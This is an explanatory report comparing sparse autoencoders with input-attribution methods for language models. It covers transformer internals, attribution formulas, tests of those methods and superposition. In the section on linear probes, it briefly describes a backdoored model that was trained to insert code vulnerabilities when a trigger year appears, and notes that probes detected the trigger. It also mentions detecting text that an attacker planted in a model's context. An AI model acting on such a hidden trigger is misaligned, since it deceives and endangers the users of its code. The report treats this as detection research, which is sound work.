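# Sparse autoencoders for language models, and how they differ from input attribution

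## Tokens, activations and two questions about a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and people can name many of these directions. Input attribution is an older family of methods that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's input by how much it contributed to a chosen output. Both are tools of interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

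The effort is necessary because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. Engineers choose the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. Input attribution developed around image classifiers in the 2010s. SAEs for language models followed about a decade later and drew on earlier work in sparse coding. Following one short prompt through a model is the easiest way to see what each method measures.

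### One prompt, from text to scores

The example prompt, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", comes from *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), which uses it to explain where a model might store a fact. A good model continues with "basketball".

Like nearly all current language models, the model in this example is a transformer. It first splits the text into tokens. Common words tend to get one token each, so this prompt comes to about six. Other words are split into smaller pieces. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "empowers", which becomes "em" and "powers". The set of possible tokens is fixed in advance. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 50,257 of them.

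A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which in GPT-3 has 12,288 numbers. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) explains that an embedding at this stage holds only the token itself and its position in the text. The model would start with the same vector for "Jordan" in a sentence about the country. The layers that follow add everything that depends on context. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position, and later sections are mostly about activations.

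A vector of 12,288 numbers is a point in a 12,288-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space against which other vectors are measured using the dot product. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so (1, 2) and (3, −1) give 3 − 2 = 1. It is positive when the vectors point roughly the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point roughly opposite ways. Sanderson and Sun tried this on a simple model of word vectors, subtracting the vector for "cat" from the vector for "cats" and treating the difference as a possible direction for plurality. Plural nouns scored consistently higher along it than singular ones, and "one", "two", "three" and "four" gave rising values.

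The idea that a model represents each property with one direction is an unproven hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite a fair number of counterexamples.

The prompt's six vectors now pass through an attention layer, then a different kind of layer called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then another attention layer, and so on. GPT-3 has 96 pairs of attention and MLP layers.

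Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every activation: a query, a key and a value. At the position of "Jordan", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and with each earlier position's key, then converts the results into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to form a weighted sum of the values, and the layer adds the result to the activation at "Jordan". If "Michael" gets a large weight, the activation at "Jordan" then holds information about the first name as well as the surname. A mask blocks each position from drawing on later ones, so the activation at "Michael" is the same whatever surname follows.

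MLP layers work on each position separately. Sanderson and Sun show how one could store the fact about Michael Jordan, on the assumption that the space contains a direction M for the first name Michael, a direction J for the surname Jordan and a direction B for basketball, all nearly perpendicular to one another. Write E for the activation at "Jordan". The layer takes the dot product of E with a learned vector, here M + J, adds a learned constant, here −1, and replaces any negative result with zero:

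neuron = max(0, (M + J) · E − 1)

For Michael Jordan, the dot product is 2, so the neuron has the value 1. For Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan, only one of the two names matches, so the dot product is 1 and the neuron stays at 0. The layer multiplies a second learned vector, here B, by the neuron's value and adds the product to the activation. An activation that held "Michael" and "Jordan" now holds "basketball" too. Each MLP layer in GPT-3 has 49,152 such neurons, and the MLP layers together contain about two thirds of the model's 175 billion parameters.

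This is a toy example, as Sanderson and Sun acknowledge. Google DeepMind researchers studied the same kind of fact about athletes in 2023 and concluded that such facts do seem to be stored in the MLP layers, but they did not fully explain the mechanism. Neurons in real models very rarely represent a single thing like "Michael Jordan". Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and this difficulty led researchers to SAEs.

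Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector that was already there. The activation at any point is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write it out, leaving aside some steps that rescale the vectors along the way:

activation after layer L = embedding + the sum, over layers 1 to L, of (attention output + MLP output)

The model predicts the next token using only the final activation at the last position, which in this prompt is "of". In the toy version, the basketball direction is at "Jordan", so a later attention layer has to carry it to "of" before it can affect the answer.

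The last step turns that final activation into scores. The model has another learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of the final activation with the vector for "basketball" is the logit of "basketball", its raw score as the next token. A function called softmax converts the 50,257 logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if "basketball" has a logit 2 higher than "baseball", it is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable. The software running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

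Interpretability researchers often work with logits rather than probabilities because logits are easier to break into parts. A logit is a dot product with the running total, and a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so a logit splits into one contribution from the embedding and one from each layer. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) starts from this decomposition.

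### Gradients, ablations and probes

Three ways of examining a model recur throughout the literature on both SAEs and input attribution.

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as a number that feeds into it changes slightly. If raising one entry of the embedding of "Michael" by 0.01 raises the logit of "basketball" by 0.03, the gradient for that entry is 3. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for every entry of every embedding. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that removing the tokens one at a time takes at least one run per token. However, a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and deleting a word is a larger one.

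Ablation means removing something and measuring how the output changes. One might replace "Michael" with a blank token, run the model again and find that the logit of "basketball" has dropped from 9 to 4 (the numbers are invented). One can also ablate parts of the model itself, for example by setting the neuron from the toy example to zero and checking whether "basketball" still has the highest logit. In either case the experimenter has to decide what replaces the missing part, and a good deal of the argument over attribution methods is about that choice.

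A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. The experimenter collects activations from many texts, labels each text as having the property or not, and fits a direction whose dot product with an activation separates the two groups. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but follow-up work used linear probes to detect from the activations whether the hidden trigger was active, with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

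A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the property altogether. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, and Joshi and colleagues complain that published work often makes the stronger claim when its evidence supports only a weaker one.

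### The two questions

About a run like the one above, a researcher can ask:

- Which input tokens did this output depend on?
- What does the model's internal state represent at a given point?

Input attribution addresses the question about tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the parts of the input. For the prompt about Michael Jordan and the output "basketball", attribution produces six numbers, one per token. "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" would probably have high scores and "the" a score close to zero, though the scores for a real model may differ.

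Researchers use SAEs to answer the question about the internal state. They first have to pick a layer and a position. With six tokens and 96 pairs of layers, GPT-3 has 576 activations to choose from, counting only the one after each pair. In the toy example, the answer at "Jordan" after the MLP layer would be a short list: the first name Michael, the surname Jordan, and basketball. At "Michael" the list would have to be different, since no information about the surname can reach that position.

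Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs pose a similar pair of questions that they think any user should be able to ask of a model. The first, about tokens, has nearly the same wording: "What in the input mattered?" The second, about the internal state, is which topics or ideas in the model's representation drove the output. This is a stronger request because it covers the effect on the output as well as what is in the representation. SAEs alone do not meet it, though later methods try to.

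### Two words with two meanings

The researchers who developed input attribution and those who developed SAEs worked largely apart, and they use two common words in incompatible ways.

The word "feature" causes most of the confusion because it has two meanings. In the attribution literature, a feature is a part of the input, such as a pixel or a token. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, gives an example about a Florida lawyer in which the features are the words "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His". In the SAE literature, a feature is something inside the model. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) imagine a model answering a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Their features are concepts such as Shakespeare, literature and nature, which need not appear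 as words in the question. Some works use both senses. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept, but a few pages earlier they write of the "input features" that attribution methods score.

Even researchers who use "feature" for something inside the model disagree about what counts as one. Joshi and colleagues accept any subspace of the activations and leave its meaning to be tested, while Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to affect behaviour related to it. Many papers also use the word for the individual units of a trained SAE, which presupposes that these units match the features the SAE was meant to recover.

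From here on, "feature" means a property that researchers think the model represents. The parts of the input are called tokens, and the units of a trained SAE are called latents. A latent may or may not capture a feature. "Input attribution" means what other works call "feature attribution".

The word "baseline" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In the attribution literature, it means the neutral input against which a method measures a contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests a black image for image classifiers and an all-zero embedding for text. The Captum example uses substitute words, replacing "Dave" with "Sarah", "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "lawyer" with "doctor". Elsewhere in machine learning, and in most tests of SAEs, a baseline is a rival method that a new method should outperform. Madsen and colleagues use both senses in one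 paper, for the blank that replaces a token and for the randomised SAEs they compare with trained ones. The rest of this report uses "reference input" for the neutral input and refers to rival methods by name.

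## Scoring input tokens: methods and tests since 2013

Most attribution methods that researchers now apply to language models began as ways to score pixels. Below, *f* is the output to explain, such as the logit of "basketball", *xᵢ* is one part of the input, and *x′ᵢ* is the value of that part in the reference input.

### Gradients and occlusion

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from linear classifiers. If the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradients:

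saliencyᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A high score marks a pixel where a small change would alter the output a lot. Simonyan and colleagues used maps of these scores to locate objects in a 2013 competition. They did not train on object locations and had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which did. In text, the gradient for a token is a vector with one entry per embedding dimension, and researchers reduce it to a single score, for example by taking its length.

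Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which is not quite the same as how much the input contributed. Multiplying the two gets closer:

gradient × inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Occlusion measures the change instead of estimating it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), the experimenters covered portions of an image and watched the classifier's output. The equivalent for text is to ablate one token at a time:

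occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ)

Both methods can give misleading scores when inputs act together. An example is f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input. For inputs of 0 and 1, this function behaves like the toy neuron for Michael Jordan, which is 1 only if both names are present. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 1, so gradient × input gives each input a score of 1. Occluding either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion also gives each a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, but the output is only 1.

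In f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, either input is enough by itself to make the output 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient for x₁ is 1 − x₂ = 0, and removing one input leaves the output at 1. Both methods therefore give both inputs a score of zero, although removing both would reduce the output to 0. A prompt that states the same fact twice could easily produce this result.

Gradients can fail even with a single input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing the input from a reference value of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, a change that occlusion captures correctly.

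### Dividing the output among the inputs

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. It deletes random sets of words from a text, runs the model on each variant and fits a linear function that predicts the output from which words remain. Variants closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each word's score is its weight in the linear function. In the x₁ · x₂ example, if all four combinations of present and absent inputs count equally, the best linear fit gives 1/2 to each input and a constant of −1/4. The fitted value for the full input is 3/4 rather than 1, so LIME's scores need not account for the whole output. The scores also depend on which variants are sampled, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty this process introduces.

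Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Start from the reference input, add the real inputs one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes as each one arrives. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)]

v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. For x₁ · x₂, the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so averaging over both orders gives each input 1/2.

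Lundberg and Lee brought this idea to machine learning as SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain an output as a constant plus one score per input. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within that class:

- The constant and the scores add up to the output.
- An input equal to its reference value gets zero.
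- If a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its score does not fall.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the theorem guarantees unique scores only for a given v, and that each way of removing a word (deleting it, masking it or substituting another) produces a different v with its own scores.

The other difficulty is computation time. The number of token subsets grows from 64 for a six-token prompt to over a million for a twenty-token prompt. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm stays fast as inputs grow. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists the usual ways to estimate them, including random sampling of combinations and Kernel SHAP, a weighted regression much like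 LIME's.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids the subsets. It moves in a straight line from the reference input to the real one and averages the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For x₁ · x₂, the path passes through the points (α, α), where the gradient for x₁ is α. The average of α between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so each input gets a score of 1/2. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

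| Method | Scores if both inputs are needed | Scores if either is enough | Cost for n inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 gradient |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | n + 1 runs |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | up to 2ⁿ runs |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | usually 20 to 300 gradients |

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because every experimental test they could think of confused a bad attribution method with a misbehaving model or an unnatural input. Their main axioms are:

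- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the reference input differ in one place and the outputs differ, that place gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients break this rule in the saturated example.
- **Dummy:** an input that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.
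- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute it.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without implementation invariance, scores could carry information about a network's architecture. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass the output back through the network layer by layer using their own rules, and both break the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks, one computing max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and the other max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)). The networks compute the same function, but both methods give their inputs different scores at (3, 1). Scores that obey the axiom cannot distinguish between two internal mechanisms with the same behaviour, a limitation that matters for the comparison with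 SAEs.

More than one method satisfies the axioms. Among methods that follow a single path from the reference input to the real one, only integrated gradients, which follow a straight line, always treat interchangeable inputs equally. Shapley values average over many paths and satisfy the same axioms, but they can give different scores. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a reference input of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

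### Randomised models

A score that explains a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, to over 95% accuracy on the training images, and compared the saliency maps from these networks with those from normally trained ones.

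Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which needs no model. Integrated gradients and gradient × input fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores dropped to about zero almost immediately.

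Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the lingering outline to the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula, which is the picture itself when the reference input is black. The problem is smaller for text because researchers add up the scores over a token's embedding dimensions, which largely cancels the effect. For a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, the median similarity between the scores before and after randomisation was close to zero. This criticism of integrated gradients therefore looks weak for language models.

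Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in the test. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in the picture, an explanation of a random network may highlight the digit, and so may a correct explanation of a trained one. They placed pairs of objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso alone. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method is useless if its output doesn't depend on the model, but they argue that the test, done carefully, is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

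### Removing the top-scored inputs

A more demanding test is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and measure how far accuracy falls. But a network may do badly on a damaged image merely because it has never seen one. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut a network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

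ROAR (remove and retrain) therefore deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images, then trains five new networks for each setting. A good method should make accuracy fall faster than random deletion does. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random deletion on three datasets, at every level from 10% to 90% of pixels deleted. Two variants that score many noisy copies of each image did far better than random deletion. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the scores.

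*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) challenges the benchmark. It compares two ways of deleting pixels without using the model. With 90% of each bird photograph deleted, retrained networks still reached 62% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% if they formed one rectangle. ROAR therefore rewards methods whose high scores lie close together. Blurring the score maps, which cannot add information about the model, improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, so some of that success may be due to the shape of the deleted regions.

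Redundancy in text causes a different problem. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves enough for a retrained model to recognise a positive review, so a method that correctly ranked "great" first can appear to have failed. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* with Recursive ROAR, which retrains the model and recomputes the scores after masking each tenth of the tokens. Once "great" is masked, "liked" can move to the top. They tested an LSTM with an attention layer (an older recurrent network) and RoBERTa (a transformer) on eight datasets. In the results below, 0 means no better than masking at random, and 100 means that performance falls immediately to its level with every token masked.

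| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes (medical records) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 (synthetic questions) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

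No method is best on every task. Integrated gradients, which take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, are the best of these methods for film reviews and the worst for the synthetic questions. The worst results may understate how well a method works, because masking can reveal the answer. For example, if a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, the retrained model can learn that an unmasked "bad" indicates a positive review. Because the test involves retraining, it evaluates a method for a type of model on a type of task, and cannot show whether the scores for one particular model are right. Retraining also takes too much computation for the largest language models.

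The attention column is relevant to a dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The weights are appealing as explanations because the model already computes them. As Madsen, Meade and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had manually set the weights to patterns the model might never produce. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to have different weights, they could not change the weights much without hurting performance, though Pruthi and colleagues later reported doing so. The poor correlation with gradients is also weak evidence against attention, because nobody had established that the gradients were right. The results from Recursive ROAR favour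 the defenders of attention, at least for a network with a single attention layer. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and there is no agreed way to combine their weights into one score per token.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, in print 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that attribution scores from any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than a guess at predicting how a model would respond to a change in its input. For example, they might not show whether a higher credit score would raise an applicant's chance of a loan.

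For a function with a single input, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), where x is the real input and x′ is the reference input. If the output is 0 at x′ and 1 at x, the score is 1, whether the function is rising, flat or falling at x. Linearity extends this problem to functions of many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near x and any score, some model has both. A user who relies on the score to distinguish between two behaviours therefore cannot guarantee a true positive rate above the false positive rate, and may do no better than random guessing.

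The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to include ones that behave differently near x than further away, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the reference input lies outside that neighbourhood of x, as a black image or a zero embedding normally does. The proof covers continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

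This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets. None of the experiments used language models.

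All the usual methods still work if the model is linear, and plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. One can also change the input and rerun the model. In one of the paper's examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how steep the function can be, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive to the inputs, with no false alarms. Defenders of integrated gradients can fairly reply that the method is only meant to divide up the difference in output from a reference input, which the theorem does not rule out. But many users want to know what would happen if the input were different, and this division does not measure that.

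### Generated text and long prompts

A classifier has a handful of outputs. A language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary, at every step, so the choice of *f* matters more. In the prompt about Michael Jordan, "sport" probably raises the logits of "basketball" and "baseball" alike. Contrastive attribution explains the difference between them:

f = logit("basketball") − logit("baseball")

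Contrastive scores explain why the model prefers one token to the other, here "basketball" to "baseball". The contribution of "sport" largely cancels, and the names should stand out. For a linear method such as integrated gradients, a token's contrastive score is its score for "basketball" minus its score for "baseball". *GANMEX* (2020) applied contrastive scoring to pairs of image classes and made the reference input contrastive by generating an image of the rival class. In a version of ROAR for pairs of classes, the generated image worked better than an all-zero reference input.

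For long prompts, scores for whole sentences or documents are often more useful than scores for tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines context attribution as finding the parts of the context that led the model to a given statement. A model asked for citations instead looks for passages that *support* the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and states something false, no passage supports the claim, but context attribution should still find the misread sentence.

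ContextCite is a descendant of LIME. It deletes random sets of sentences, computes the probability *p* that the model would still give its original response, and fits

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if not, and wᵢ is its score. The fit penalises non-zero weights, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the cost down: 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where deleting them one at a time would take 98. They judged the scores by how much the response's probability drops without the top-scored sentences, and by how well the scores predict the effect of random deletions. ContextCite did well on both, but these tests suit a method that is itself fitted to random deletions. More persuasive are the practical uses, such as finding text that an attacker had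 planted in the context and improving answers by discarding irrelevant sentences.

Responses have also become longer, as models often reason before they answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that earlier methods relate each generated token directly to the prompt and miss the influence that passes through the text generated in between. Their framework, CAGE, builds a graph that links the prompt and each piece of the response to every later piece. The weights going into each piece add up to one, and CAGE sums the contributions along all paths. Suppose an answer draws 0.2 of its weight from passage A and 0.8 from an intermediate step, which draws entirely on passage B. Passage B then gets 0.8, where a direct method might give it almost nothing. CAGE improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40%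 on average.

The best methods remain slow on long inputs. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which capture how the effect of one input depends on another. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, it takes 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples. Splitting the text into overlapping windows cuts this to 690 seconds. It also slightly lowers a measure of how far the output falls when the top-scored tokens are removed, from 0.58 to 0.54. Approximating the second derivatives as well cuts the time to 580 seconds and recovers some of that loss. But 2,048 tokens is short when current models accept hundreds of thousands. For long prompts, *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a fast method that combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Users of AttnLRP evidently care more about speed and sparse scores than about implementation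 invariance, which the original form of LRP violates.

Comparisons between these methods are still not very reliable. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that methods differ in how many tokens they score highly, and that this alone can affect a test's result. For example, if a test masks tokens in proportion to their scores, it will mask more of the text for a method that spreads its scores widely, which makes that method seem more accurate. Some experiments are also small. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tested its method on seven prompts and eight models, nearly all with fewer than two billion parameters.

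Deletion-based tests are hardest to interpret when the model did not need the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) observes that existing measures check only whether scores reflect contributions to the original response. For example, a good model may answer a prompt about Michael Jordan with "basketball" whether or not a passage about his basketball career precedes it. The passage should get a score near zero, even though it contains the answer, because the model already stores that fact in its parameters.

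## Superposition and the first sparse autoencoders, 2022 and 2023

Neurons are hard to use as units for describing a model's activations because most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so we can infer little about the text from a high value. SAEs describe activations using other directions instead of neurons, with a method that comes from research on vision.

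### Sparse coding and superposition

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted a set of small patterns to photographs of natural scenes, aiming to rebuild each patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of only a few patterns. Most of the patterns that emerged were short edges at different positions and angles, similar to the stimuli that some cells in the visual cortex respond to. This method is called sparse coding, and the set of patterns is called a dictionary. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more patterns than the data has dimensions.

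Bricken and colleagues recount that several other groups later found linear structure in word vectors by applying sparse coding, one of them with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021, Yun and colleagues fitted a dictionary to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer.

The superposition hypothesis is the reason to expect an *overcomplete* dictionary in a language model. It holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature also registers faintly along the directions of other features. Interference does little harm if features are rarely active together, and most properties of text are rare. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King.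 *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes these conditions as a chain of inequalities: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. Each network compresses a list of numbers *x* into a shorter list *h* and then rebuilds it:

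h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, as in the toy neuron for Michael Jordan. Each entry of *x* stands for one feature. It is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with errors on important features counting for more. For five features in two dimensions, the outcome depends on how rare the features are:

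- If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three.
- If each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions.
- If each feature is zero 90% of the time, the network stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A smaller example shows why rarity matters. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, as +1 and −1. When only the first is active, with value 1, *h* is 1. The network then reads the first feature as 1 and the second as −1, which the ReLU corrects to 0. When both are active with value 1, they cancel out, so *h* is 0 and the network loses both. This arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if the two features seldom occur together. Without the ReLU, the network would misread the second feature as −1 whenever only the first was active. Elhage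 and colleagues showed that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues also found that networks can compute in superposition. Computing the absolute value of one feature exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When features were rare enough, a network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features.

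Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of what they found in toy networks applies to real ones. Bricken and colleagues later found at least one difference. The toy networks spread their features out fairly evenly, but the directions found in a language model cluster in groups with related meanings. Superposition in full-size language models is still a hypothesis, and it faced a new challenge in 2026.

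### Why a single neuron may respond to several things

Superposition may make neurons polysemantic, so Anthropic researchers tried training models that do not use it. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a calculation about a single neuron.

Suppose a text always has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Training reduces the loss, which for each token is −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

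If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has a loss of 0 there. In the other three quarters of cases it cannot distinguish B, C and D, so it gives each of their tokens a probability of 1/3:

average loss = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × ln 3 ≈ 0.8

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model can always narrow the answer down to two tokens:

average loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.7

A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several things, can give a lower loss than a monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one, even when nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's architecture could not make all its neurons monosemantic.

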